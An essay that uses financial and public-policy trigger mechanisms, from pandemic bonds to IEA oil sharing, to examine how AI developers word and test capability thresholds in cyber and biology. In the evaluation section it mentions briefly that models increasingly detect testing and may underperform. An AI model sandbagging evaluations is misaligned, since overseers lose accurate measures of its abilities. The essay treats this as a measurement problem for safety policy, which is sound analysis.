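The Bank stresses that the outbreak met the conditions early, when the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total. But that count seems to be for 31 March, more than two weeks before AIR's announcement. By 24 April, those countries had 35,195 cases, more than seven times as many, according to the World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020). WSJ's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that disaster-aid specialists harshly criticised the delay.

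Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020) says the programme drew criticism before Covid-19, when some of its bonds and insurance contracts paid nothing in the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018. The programme also had a cash fund controlled by a committee. Using its judgment, the committee did better than the formula in this case, sending $61.4 million to fight Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019.

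Still, the bonds paid out at a time when ordinary promises of aid might well have been broken. Markets were crashing and rich countries had epidemics of their own, so almost everyone who might have given money had an urgent use for it at home. But bondholders had handed over their money in 2017, so the Bank didn't have to ask them for it. They lost $132.5 million, and the insurance contracts supplied the rest. The delay came from the conditions, not from anyone's reluctance to pay. Strict conditions probably made the cover cheaper, since investors accept lower interest if they are less likely to lose their money. The Bank didn't renew the scheme when the bonds matured in July 2020.

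### Credit Suisse: the number that didn't move

Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds are debts that a bank can stop owing in a crisis, so that bondholders bear some of its losses. Regulators encouraged them after the 2008 financial crisis. Credit Suisse's bonds had two main triggers. The first was the bank's capital ratio (roughly, its shareholders' stake compared with its risky assets) falling below a set level. The second, a "viability event", covered cases where the bank needed extraordinary state support to survive. It depended on what the authorities did and how they judged the bank's condition.

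On 19 March 2023, UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse in a rescue arranged by the Swiss government, and the financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write the bonds down to zero. Bondholders lost CHF 16.5 billion. Shareholders, who would usually lose everything before bondholders lose anything, still received something from UBS.

The capital trigger hadn't fired because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. Its immediate trouble was that customers were withdrawing their money, and a bank can run out of cash even when its capital is adequate on paper. The rescue included a public liquidity backstop of up to CHF 100 billion. The automatic trigger measured capital rather than liquidity, so the authorities used the one that required a decision. FINMA also relied partly on an emergency ordinance the government had issued for the rescue.

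On 1 October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court overturned FINMA's order to write off Credit Suisse bonds. It held that the viability event hadn't occurred, because the bank was sufficiently capitalised, and that the relevant article of the emergency ordinance was unconstitutional (JURIST, *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025; Borel & Barbey, *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court has annulled FINMA's decision on Credit Suisse*, 2025). This was a partial decision in a case brought by three investors, the first of about 360 proceedings involving some 3,000 parties (Bahar, 2025). The court did not rule on what the annulment would mean for bondholders, as FINMA (2025) stressed when it announced its appeal.

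UBS appealed too. The Federal Supreme Court then suspended the lower court's decision, so the bonds stay written down for now (Mondaq, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). In March 2026 the court also refused bondholders access to files on the discussions between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026).

Claimants have lost two cases in the United States. In July 2026 a New York appeals court dismissed a claim of about $370 million because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and had sovereign immunity, as SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme* reports. In October another New York court confirmed an arbitration award against two former Credit Suisse managers whose bonuses were tied to the bonds. They had argued that FINMA had no legal basis for the write-down because the bank met its capital minimum, according to AWP's *UBS gewinnt US-Rechtsstreit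 um Boni für CS-Manager*. Neither ruling binds the Swiss court. The appeal over the bonds was still pending there in October 2026, when Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* reported that the court had upheld other bonus cuts from the same rescue.

The write-down took effect at once, and more than three years later it is still unclear whether it was lawful. Acting first and leaving the litigation for later helped the rescue, but the write-down may turn out to have unlawfully taken CHF 16.5 billion from investors. The Swiss government published new rules on FINMA's powers in viability events in October 2025, which suggests it thought the old ones were too unclear.

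### How a money market gate helped cause a run

Money market funds hold short-term debt, and investors use them much like bank accounts. *Prime* funds lend to companies and banks, and that debt can be hard to sell in a crisis. After investors rushed to withdraw money from prime funds in 2008, the SEC gave the funds new ways to slow withdrawals. These measures took effect in 2016 and depended on a fund's weekly liquid assets, meaning its cash, certain government debt and anything else that would turn into cash within a week.

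If those assets fell below 30 percent of the total, the fund's board could charge investors up to 2 percent to withdraw, or impose a *gate* that stopped withdrawals for up to ten business days. Below 10 percent, a fee of 1 percent applied unless the board decided against it. Each fund had to publish this percentage daily. The SEC hoped that fees and gates would give panicking investors time to calm down. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that the measures would give investors a strong incentive to withdraw early.

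Suppose that liquid assets make up 40 percent of a fund and that it pays withdrawals out of them. Once investors have taken out about 14 percent of the fund, liquid assets are down to 30 percent of what remains, and the board may shut the gate. Anyone who needs the money next week therefore has a reason to withdraw before that happens.

In the two weeks from 11 March 2020, investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30 percent, from the prime funds that were open to institutions generally. No fund imposed a gate or a fee, but the threat of one seems to have been enough to prompt investors to leave. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that withdrawals sped up markedly as a fund's weekly liquid assets approached the 30 percent threshold. They found no such pattern in the 2008 run, when withdrawals were similar in size but funds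 had no gates. *Daily* liquid assets, which should matter more to a frightened investor but had no connection with gates, did not predict withdrawals.

Low liquidity could have been an effect of the run, since funds sell their most liquid assets to pay investors who leave. To address this, Cipriani and La Spada (2020), in *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, used each fund's average liquidity in the last quarter of 2019, before the crisis. Having 10 percentage points less liquidity raised a fund's daily withdrawals by 1.1 points during the run. They also compared offshore funds that had the same kind of investors but different rules. Funds exempt from gates and fees had daily withdrawals 1.3 points lower than the others. Ordinary households, by contrast, apparently took no notice of the threshold.

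These two studies are the best evidence from the four cases that a trigger can provoke the event it was meant to stop. They don't show that gates started the run. The pandemic also frightened investors, some investors needed cash for other reasons, and some funds with plenty of liquid assets also had large withdrawals.

The threshold also changed what fund managers did. Funds hold liquid assets to pay investors who withdraw, but managers were reluctant to use them if that would bring the fund closer to 30 percent. According to *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress*, they mostly sold less liquid assets instead, which may have worsened the cash shortage across the market. Some owners supported their funds by buying assets from them. Goldman Sachs bought about $1.8 billion from two of its funds and Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one, in both cases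 to keep the funds above the threshold, according to the Cato Institute's *Recent Trouble among Money Market Mutual Funds*. The Federal Reserve then set up an emergency lending programme, and withdrawals slowed. One fund fell below 30 percent. Its board imposed neither a gate nor a fee, but investors kept leaving, and the fund decided to close that July.

The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) removed these temporary gates and the link between fees and liquid assets. The SEC considered letting boards impose gates at their own discretion, without a threshold, but decided that the possibility of a gate could still frighten investors into leaving. It raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 percent and required institutional prime funds to charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of the fund. Investors can't easily predict that fee from the previous day's figures,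 because it depends on how much other investors withdraw that day.

### Why the payments happened

The circuit breakers and the pandemic bonds worked even though the shock hit everyone, because no one had to choose to accept a loss during it. The bond investors had already handed over the money they stood to lose. The exchanges had already agreed to stop together, and a computer signaled when. Money market fund boards, by contrast, had to decide on the day whether to shut out their own customers, and none of them did so, knowing that rival funds might stay open.

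Outside execution helps mainly with the temptation to back out, and doesn't ensure that the trigger is a good one. AIR applied the growth formula as written, and the poorest countries still had to wait. FINMA was independent of Credit Suisse, but a court later found that it had acted without the required trigger event. The exchanges were able to adjust their triggers after a series of false alarms and missed crashes. Nobody will have that experience to learn from if a promise is likely to be triggered only once or twice, as with a halt to the training of an AI model.

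### What an AI developer could copy

Automatic shutdown is the easiest part to copy, at least for conditions that a machine can measure. A developer could set its systems to stop a training run, or end outside access to a model, if a security monitor goes down or detects that someone is copying the model's weights. Staff who aren't responsible for the product's revenue should control the restart. The developer should also rehearse the procedure. American exchanges test their circuit breakers four times a year, and while preparing for a 2019 test they discovered they had different plans for reopening after a full-day closure. A short first halt, with a wide gap before any severe response, would make a false alarm less disruptive and reduce the temptation to rush to act before the trigger fires.

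Developers can also pay for safeguards in advance. A developer that builds secure storage before it trains a dangerous model doesn't have to find the money or the engineers during a crisis. It could also deposit money with a trustee, who would give it away if an outside assessor found that the developer had broken its promise. In the five-developer model, a developer facing a cost of 4 breaks its promise if the other four do, because the penalty has fallen to 1. A deposit of 3 would raise the penalty back to 4, so the developer would keep its promise. Unlike the rest of the penalty, the deposit doesn't shrink when other developers break their promises.

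It would be hard to decide how large the deposit should be. The pandemic bonds had a fixed maximum payout, but a developer that pauses could lose an unknown amount of revenue for an unknown time, and a deposit much smaller than that loss would do little to influence its decision. The assessor would also need to be willing to declare a breach during a crisis. If that seems doubtful, the developer could have the trustee pay out unless the assessor certifies in time that the developer has carried out the promised response.

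A trading halt does little to any one firm's competitive position because all its competitors stop at the same moment, and no single developer can arrange that. A developer also can't reduce a model's ability to help with a weapon to a number that a computer reads every second. Someone has to judge whether the model has that ability, so a shutdown that waits for this judgment isn't fully automatic. Markets can also reopen after a mistaken halt, whereas a developer can't recall weights it has already published.

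A published threshold could produce a magnet effect in AI too, although none of the financial studies tested for one. A developer that expects its next model to cross the threshold might rush to release the current one, or limit testing to keep the score just below the threshold, much as fund managers protected their 30 percent. The SEC responded by making the trigger harder to predict. That would be a problem for a safety promise, because outsiders need to know the threshold to check whether the developer has crossed it. A developer could publish the threshold but let an outside evaluator choose the test dates and questions, which would leave less room for last-minute manoeuvres.

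## Triggers that someone must declare: evidence from public policy

People have to judge whether a model has a dangerous ability, so safety commitments are less like circuit breakers than like rules that take effect only when a minister, a supervisor or a committee declares that a condition holds. Four such rules came under severe strain between 1979 and 2020. The outcomes depended partly on who had to decide whether the condition held, and at least as much on what would happen if they made no decision.

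### Europe suspends its borrowing limits

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limits government borrowing, and its best-known limit is a deficit of 3 percent of national output. Its *general escape clause* lets all member governments depart from the limits during a severe economic downturn in the eurozone or the whole Union. Declaring such a downturn releases governments from a promise, whereas the triggers in AI developers' frameworks require developers to act on one. The clause is a public-policy counterpart to the escape clause Karnofsky recommended for developers whose rivals don't comply.

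On 20 March 2020 the European Commission argued that the Pact's ordinary flexibility wouldn't cover the spending the pandemic required. Three days later the finance ministers agreed that the downturn met the condition for using the general escape clause, and declared themselves "fully committed" to the Pact, according to EU Reporter's *Coronavirus finance ministers agree to the use of the general escape clause* (2020). Agence Europe noted that this was the clause's first use.

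The ministers were ruling on limits to their own spending, and the pandemic had given them all the same reason to suspend those limits. There was no unaffected government to defend the rules. Even so, an impartial judge would almost certainly have agreed with the ministers. A government that insisted on a 3 percent deficit in 2020 would have had to cut spending or raise taxes while businesses were shut and hospitals were filling up. If every government had done so, each would also have further reduced demand for its neighbours' exports. The ministers used an existing clause in the circumstances it described, so they suspended their promise lawfully, and they were probably right to do so.

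Governments elsewhere did much the same. About 90 percent of countries ran deficits larger than their rules allowed in 2020, according to The Business Post's *Pandemic tests resilience and credibility of fiscal rules* (2022). That figure measures deficits, so it doesn't count formal suspensions of the rules. Countries without an escape clause had to suspend or change their rules ad hoc. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Davoodi, Elger and colleagues, 2022) describes the widespread use of escape clauses as one of the novelties of the crisis.

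Ending the suspension was harder. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised in *Fiscal rules, escape clauses, and large shocks* that a government invoking an escape clause should explain its reasons, show that they match the trigger in the law, state how long the suspension will last, and set out how it will return to the rules. The European ministers gave their reasons and pointed to the trigger but set no end date.

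In March 2021 the European Commission (2021) expected to end the suspension of the EU's debt rules as of 2023. The decision would depend mainly on economic activity returning to its pre-crisis level, which the Commission forecast for about the middle of 2022. The suspension lasted until the end of 2023, a year longer than expected and almost four years in all. Paolo Gentiloni, the commissioner for the economy, defended it in Table.Media's *Brussels announces end to suspension of debt rules* (2023) as a cushion against both Covid and the war in Ukraine. By then the Commission had also decided that going back to the old rules alone would not be appropriate, and a revised set replaced them in 2024.

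The IMF later concluded in *Fiscal rules and fiscal councils* (2025) that escape clauses had provided needed flexibility, but that extending them beyond the initial shock undermined the credibility of the rules. That seems fair. Lohmann's scheme depends on a penalty for using the override, but the European ministers faced almost no penalty for using theirs, since they all did so together, and almost none for keeping it going.

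The revised rules let a single country depart from its spending path in exceptional circumstances outside its control. In 2025 the Commission invited governments to request this together so that they could spend more on defence. That July the Council, where member governments vote, approved requests from fifteen countries, which may exceed their limits by up to 1.5 percent of national output a year until 2028. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had begun more than three years earlier. The threat may well justify the spending, but a four-year rearmament programme differs considerably from the sudden shock people usually have in mind when they write an escape clause.

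### American banks and a trigger that fires late

American bank supervisors have less freedom than the European ministers had. Since 1991, Congress has required them to take *prompt corrective action* when a bank runs short of capital, to limit losses to the deposit insurance fund, as the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* explains. Congress acted after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when supervisors let insolvent lenders stay open and their losses grew.

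The law sorts banks into five bands according to their capital. A bank that drops into the third band must submit a plan to rebuild its capital and faces limits on growth and dividends. The restrictions are tighter in the fourth band. In the lowest band, where capital is 2 percent of assets or less, supervisors generally have 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator. They may choose another course, but they must document why it would work better.

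In 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that these rules hadn't prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund in the wave of bank failures that began in 2007. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were comparable to those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

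This result is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that the rules were useless. A comparison of failed banks leaves out the banks that raised new capital under pressure and survived, which are the ones the rules would have helped most. Supervisors also kept closing banks throughout the crisis, more than 300 between 2007 and 2010, whereas liquidations were very rare in the earlier systemic crises that Acharya and Yorulmazer describe. Legal compulsion may explain this difference for small and medium-sized banks, but the government rescued the largest ones with public money under separate emergency powers.

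Much of the trouble came from what the trigger measured. A bank's reported capital falls only when the bank recognises its losses, which may be long after its loans have gone bad. Suppose a bank has 100 in loans and 8 in capital. It has lent 20 to property developers who will repay only half, so it will lose 10 and is already insolvent. If it has recognised only 3 of that loss, it reports capital of 5 against assets of 97, or about 5.2 percent. In 2008 that would have put it in the top band on the simplest of the law's measures. Supervisors who suspected the truth could have used their other powers, but this rule would not have forced them to.

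GAO therefore examined whether other financial indicators could help identify troubled banks, and it recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier. Capital was also the wrong measure at Credit Suisse.

### The oil-sharing scheme that members never activated

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the oil crisis of the previous winter, and promised in a treaty to share their oil in the next one. The IEA's own history, written in the mid-1990s, describes three triggers:

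- If the group loses 7 percent of its oil supply, or can reasonably expect to, each member must cut its consumption by 7 percent.
- If the group loses 12 percent, each member must cut its consumption by 10 percent.
- If a single country loses more than 7 percent of its normal consumption, it absorbs the first 7 percent and the other members share the rest. A country that lost 15 percent would bear 7 itself and receive 8.

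The founders wanted to keep politics out of the finding. In 1973–74 a joint response had needed the agreement of every country in the OECD, the club of industrial economies, so any one of them could have stopped it. Under the treaty, the agency's Secretariat, a staff of international civil servants, makes the finding. Oil sharing then begins within 24 days unless the Governing Board, made up of the member governments, votes to stop it. When the history appeared, stopping it took about three-quarters of the members, holding at least 60 percent of the votes. Neither the United States alone nor the European Union countries together could block it.

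The treaty even contains a penalty that takes effect without a vote. If a member doesn't cut its consumption, the agency calculates its share of the oil as though it had, and the member goes short by the difference. According to the history, serious failures by some members would doubtless weaken the resolve of the others, much as in the five-developer model.

The scheme faced its first big test in December 1978, when revolution stopped almost all of Iran's oil exports. A later IEA factsheet puts the loss at about 5.6 million barrels a day for six months, not counting extra production elsewhere. That was more than a tenth of consumption outside the centrally planned economies. In March 1979, after allowing for other supplies, the Board expected a shortage of about 2 million barrels a day. This was 5 percent of members' consumption, still below the 7 percent threshold for the group as a whole.

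The Board agreed that members would reduce their demand by those 2 million barrels. It called this a matter of "firm political determination" and not a legal commitment. It set a target for the group but none for individual countries, so no country could clearly fail. According to the IEA's own history, this substantially impaired the measure.

Some individual countries had already lost more than 7 percent by the Secretariat's own assessment. Sweden was one of them, and in May 1979 it asked the agency to activate the scheme on its behalf, the only formal request the agency received in its first two decades. The Board found "insufficient support" and asked the Secretariat to study the case further. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union, price controls and technical problems. In June several oil companies told the agency they were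 willing to consider helping, the causes of the shortage began to fade, and the agency took no formal action. Turkey later reported a serious shortage, and the agency was still consulting about it when pipeline deliveries resumed in January 1981.

It is hard to say whether the members broke their promise to Sweden. The treaty requires activation whenever a country loses more than 7 percent, and Sweden had. The founders had apparently not meant the scheme to cover every kind of shortage, but no one had written down the exclusions when Sweden made its request. The clearest statement of what the founders meant came a year later, in June 1980, when the agency's executive director wrote to member governments at the Board's request. The letter excluded normal market fluctuations, strikes, ordinary operational difficulties and shortages that would soon end. The Board then directed the Secretariat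 to follow the letter in future findings.

The founders had made it very difficult to stop oil sharing once the Secretariat had made a finding, but not to avoid a finding. If the Secretariat had formally declared Sweden's shortage, Sweden's opponents would have needed an overwhelming majority to block the response. Instead, the case reached the Board as a request for help, and Sweden had to find supporters among governments that would have had to give up oil.

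Not activating the scheme may still have been sensible, because it was costly and slow to operate. But oil prices doubled during 1979 and later reached about $40 a barrel, and according to the history, the crisis did severe economic damage. Members concluded that even a loss below 7 percent could hurt them badly. In 1981 and 1984 the Board adopted looser procedures, under which governments consult early in a disruption and can agree to release emergency oil stocks, whatever the size of the shortage.

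Members have relied on this kind of agreement since. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions, the first in 1991 and the largest on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks after the war on Iran began. In the largest, members agreed to release 400 million barrels, a fifth of their stocks (Pal and Chen, 2026, *IEA Weighs Further Oil Stock Releases as War on Iran Continues*). IEA head Fatih Birol told journalists that no specific oil price would trigger another release and that each country would decide for itself how to save fuel. By April world oil supply was 12.8 million barrels a day lower than in February (City AM, *IEA warns of ‘record’ oil drawdown*), a fall of about 12 percent. The treaty measures members' own supply, which may have fallen by more or less than that. In October members agreed to speed up the release and give priority to diesel (Abnett and Hansen,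 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*).

The 2026 release is decent evidence that governments can act quickly together without a fixed trigger, but releasing stocks was much easier for them than sharing oil would have been. A government that releases stocks lowers prices for its own voters as well as everyone else's, whereas sharing would have made some governments give up oil to others during a shortage. Demand cuts have also become more optional. They are compulsory once the sharing scheme is active, but a 2026 IEA report describes them as measures that members must have ready and *can* use in a collective action.

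### A committee rules twice on Greece

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates them if the borrower defaults. In 2012 a committee of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, decided whether a *credit event*, such as a default or a forced restructuring, had occurred. Hedge funds, large banks and investment houses sat on the committee, according to ForexLive's *Clarifies That ISDA Found ECB CAC Exemption Doesn’t Subordinate Others*. Firms like these buy and sell these swaps, so the members could gain or lose money from their own ruling.

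Greece was then asking its private creditors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. In February its parliament passed a law providing for *collective action clauses*, which would let a large enough majority of bondholders impose the exchange on the rest. The European Central Bank, which also held Greek bonds, was exempt. The question posted on the website of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees was whether passing this law, with its 53.5 percent cut to the bonds' face value, was already a credit event. One argument for yes was that the exemption had put other creditors behind the central bank for repayment.

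On 1 March the committee unanimously decided that neither the exemption nor the planned exchange was a credit event. It added that the situation was still changing and that new facts might change its decision. By 9 March Greece had used the clauses to reduce what it owed to every holder of the affected bonds, including those who had refused the exchange. That day the committee unanimously declared a credit event (ISDA, 2012). The law firm Reed Smith (2012) explained that using the clauses had made the loss involuntary, which brought it within the contract's definition of a restructuring. The committee scheduled an auction for 19 March to set the payout on $3.2 billion of swaps, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Confirms Greece Credit Event; USD3.2 Bln In CDS Triggered*.

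The committee had a defensible reason for both rulings. On 1 March Greece had the power to force losses on unwilling bondholders but had not used it, and by 9 March it had. The first ruling therefore need not have been an attempt by the banks to avoid paying. The episode was also a fairly easy test of the committee's honesty, because some members probably stood to gain from a payout, $3.2 billion was a manageable sum for a whole market, and a second refusal might have convinced customers that the swaps were worthless.

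The definition left a gap, because if Greece had persuaded every bondholder to accept the exchange, all of them could have lost more than half of their bonds' face value without a credit event. Someone who had bought a swap to protect against losses might have got nothing.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

| Case | Who makes the finding | Their stake in the answer | If nobody acts | Afterwards |
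|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU borrowing limits, 2020 | Commission and finance ministers | High: a yes freed the ministers' own budgets | The limits apply, but once ministers suspend them they stay suspended | The suspension ended after almost four years, and new rules replaced the old |
| US bank capital, 2007–2010 | Supervisors, largely from what banks report | Moderate: a failure can expose weak supervision | The law requires restrictions once reported capital is low, but unrecognised losses delay them | The rules stayed in force |
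| Oil sharing, 1979 | IEA Secretariat or Governing Board | Low for the Secretariat, high for governments that would give up oil | No sharing without a finding, but sharing goes ahead after one | The scheme stayed in the treaty, and members turned to looser measures |
| Greek swaps, 2012 | Committee of banks and investors | Direct, though members' interests probably differed | No payout | The committee ruled again eight days later |

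Four cases are too few to separate these factors, and they aren't a random sample. Each is well known because it went wrong, came close to going wrong or caused an argument, while rules that worked without incident leave less of a record. The decision-makers also had legal powers that AI developers lack. American supervisors can seize a bank, and the buyer of a swap can sue for payment. Most safety promises are voluntary, and developers usually judge their own models, so these cases probably overstate how firmly a developer will act on a finding. A developer does have one advantage, which is that its board can act without the consent of two dozen governments.

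With those limits in mind, the comparison gives only modest support to the idea that an independent decider is enough. The IEA's Secretariat was neutral and had exceptional authority, but the scheme was not activated even when some members were over the threshold. The swaps committee declared the credit event as soon as the facts clearly called for it, even though it had money at stake. The kind of fact each body had to establish may have mattered more than independence. Greece used the clauses publicly and on a particular day, whereas the Secretariat had to estimate both normal and disrupted oil supplies to measure a shortage, and then decide whether the cause qualified. A developer deciding whether a model gives novices substantial help with a weapon is much closer to the Secretariat's position, so it will probably have plenty of respectable reasons to study the matter further.

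The most useful lesson a developer could take from these cases is therefore to apply safeguards by default, before anyone has found that a threshold was crossed. The oil treaty and the American bank rules both compel a strong response, but only after the Secretariat has declared a shortage or a bank has reported its losses. A developer could instead promise to treat each new frontier model as over the threshold until someone shows that it isn't, so that the safeguards stay on during any delay. Anthropic did something similar when it activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025.

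This default would sometimes put expensive protections on harmless models. Developers can probably accept that if the response is tighter security or filters on dangerous questions. A halt to training would be much harder to accept, because every inconclusive test would stop work and developers would face intense pressure to call results conclusive.

An escape clause needs the opposite default, so that the exception lapses unless someone renews it. If the European suspension had expired every December, ministers would surely have renewed it for 2021. They would also have had to publicly justify renewing it for 2023, by which time the Commission had expected the economy to have recovered.

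## Writing a capability threshold whose crossing can be shown

A developer can treat every new frontier model as over the threshold until someone shows that it isn't, but only if there is a way to show this. That depends on how the developer words the threshold and what it can test before release. If no test can establish whether a model has crossed the threshold, a developer under pressure can always argue that its commitment was never triggered.

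### From an ability to a finding

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, describes most of the steps between a danger and a decision. For cyber attack they look roughly like this:

1. **Threat scenario.** The developer works out who could use a model to cause severe harm, and how. One example is a criminal gang that breaks into company networks and demands a ransom.
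2. **Wording.** It describes the least a model would have to do for the gang to succeed. Google calls this a critical capability level.
3. **Proxy test.** Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they use a stand-in. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, favour a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture.
4. **Elicitation.** Testers try to draw out everything the model can do by giving it tools, computing power and repeated attempts.
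5. **Safety margin.** Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.
6. **Decision.** Somebody weighs the results and makes the finding.

How testers elicit a model's abilities greatly affects its score. On the simulated network, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A low score may therefore only mean that the token budget was too small. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then perform below their best.

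Nobody knows how wide the safety margin should be. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure. Google may move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense if the threshold was in the wrong place, but a developer in a hurry could also move a well-placed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, and Google decided that it had not reached the critical level, according to the model card that ConductAtlas reproduces.

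### Three developers' wording on cyber attack

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in July 2026, partly using versions that Anthropic and Google had already replaced. Their comparison still holds for cyber attack, because Google kept its wording in the newer version and Anthropic still has no cyber threshold. OpenAI's latest published thresholds are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

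| Developer and version | What triggers the response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Ability |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a goal | Ability |
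| Google, April 2026 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No cyber threshold | None |

A developer can show that a model has crossed an ability threshold by demonstrating the ability. Whether a model crosses a threshold for added harm also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their victims defend themselves. If defenders used AI to repair flaws quickly, a model could meet OpenAI's "High" definition without adding much harm, and so stay below Google's threshold. Harm is what people care about, but nobody can observe expected harm, so two honest experts could disagree about it indefinitely.

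OpenAI's wording is easier to test, though parts of it are also vague, such as how many systems count as "many". A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the "High" level requires a model to automate attacks, even though a model might make human attackers far more dangerous well before it can do so.

Two models from April 2026 show how much the choice of threshold matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the whole simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated it "High" and introduced safeguards, including an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, luck may explain part of the gap, but Mythos Preview clearly had the ability too. Anthropic may have taken precautions, but no cyber threshold in its policy required them. An earlier version of the policy had named cyber attack as a possible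 serious risk and left the threshold to be set later, but Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 before setting one.

### Putting added harm into numbers

Anterola and colleagues try to put both types of threshold on one scale. For each kind of attack, they estimate a year's expected harm:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success

Their baseline for stolen passwords is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 percent succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. If a model increases the number of attempts by a tenth and the success rate to 12 percent, the harm rises by about $26 billion, to about $106 billion. The researchers add up such differences across all kinds of attack, then adjust the total for how widely the developer releases the model.

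A model as capable as Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were open to the public. California's Senate Bill 53 uses $1 billion of damage to define a catastrophe. To keep the added harm below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows.

These figures are very rough. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, assumed defenders get no help from AI, and compared an annual total with a legal figure for a single incident. Their estimate of global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. The conclusion about public access is more reliable than the total. Even if global cybercrime is $100 billion a year and all the added low-skill attacks are excluded, the model would still add about $3.7 billion, though this also depends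 on guesses about how much it helps skilled attackers.

The paper's proposed trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model can capture the whole simulated network with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts chosen in advance. No model did this before 2026. This is the most promising threshold in the paper because an outside tester with access to the network could check the result. Nobody could enforce it yet, because California penalises developers only for failing to follow their own frameworks.

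The statistical rule needs work because one lucky run can still set off the trigger. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), a single success always puts the lower end above zero.

Running too few attempts may be the bigger problem. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. With 60 attempts, the chance that it fails every time is about 5 percent. A developer should therefore decide what success rate would be dangerous and promise enough attempts to detect it. The threshold might then read: "The response is due if the model captures the network at least once in 60 attempts, each with 100 million tokens, on a network run by an outside evaluator."

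### Biology's "zone of ambiguity"

In biology, Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record to check an estimate against. They also found no test that covers the whole path to an attack, that several companies have validated, and that current models haven't already mastered.

Existing tests mostly measure knowledge. On a test of practical virology, leading models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. But an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the pathogen, and a model that explains virology well may help much less with those. Researchers warn that automated laboratories and AI design tools are weakening these barriers, so developers can't rely on them indefinitely.

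Even a good measurement could support opposite findings, depending on how the threshold is worded. Suppose a novice has a 30 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and then a 1 percent chance of completing everything else, which gives a 0.3 percent chance of success overall. A model that raises the first figure to 90 percent triples the overall chance, to 0.9 percent. That model easily crosses a threshold defined as doubling the attacker's chance of success, but falls far short of Karnofsky's tripwire, which requires a chance of something like 10 percent.

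Anthropic ran into the measurement problem with its own models and called the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

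Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, then published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April. A six-month trial that began with the release of Opus 4.5 would have ended in late May, too late for either of the newer models.

Faster trials have not settled the matter. Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's scores on writing laboratory protocols, and had set a twofold improvement in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4 produced a 1.82-fold improvement and Opus 4.5 a 1.97-fold one, while Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so nobody can be confident that the true improvement from Opus 4.5 was less than twofold.

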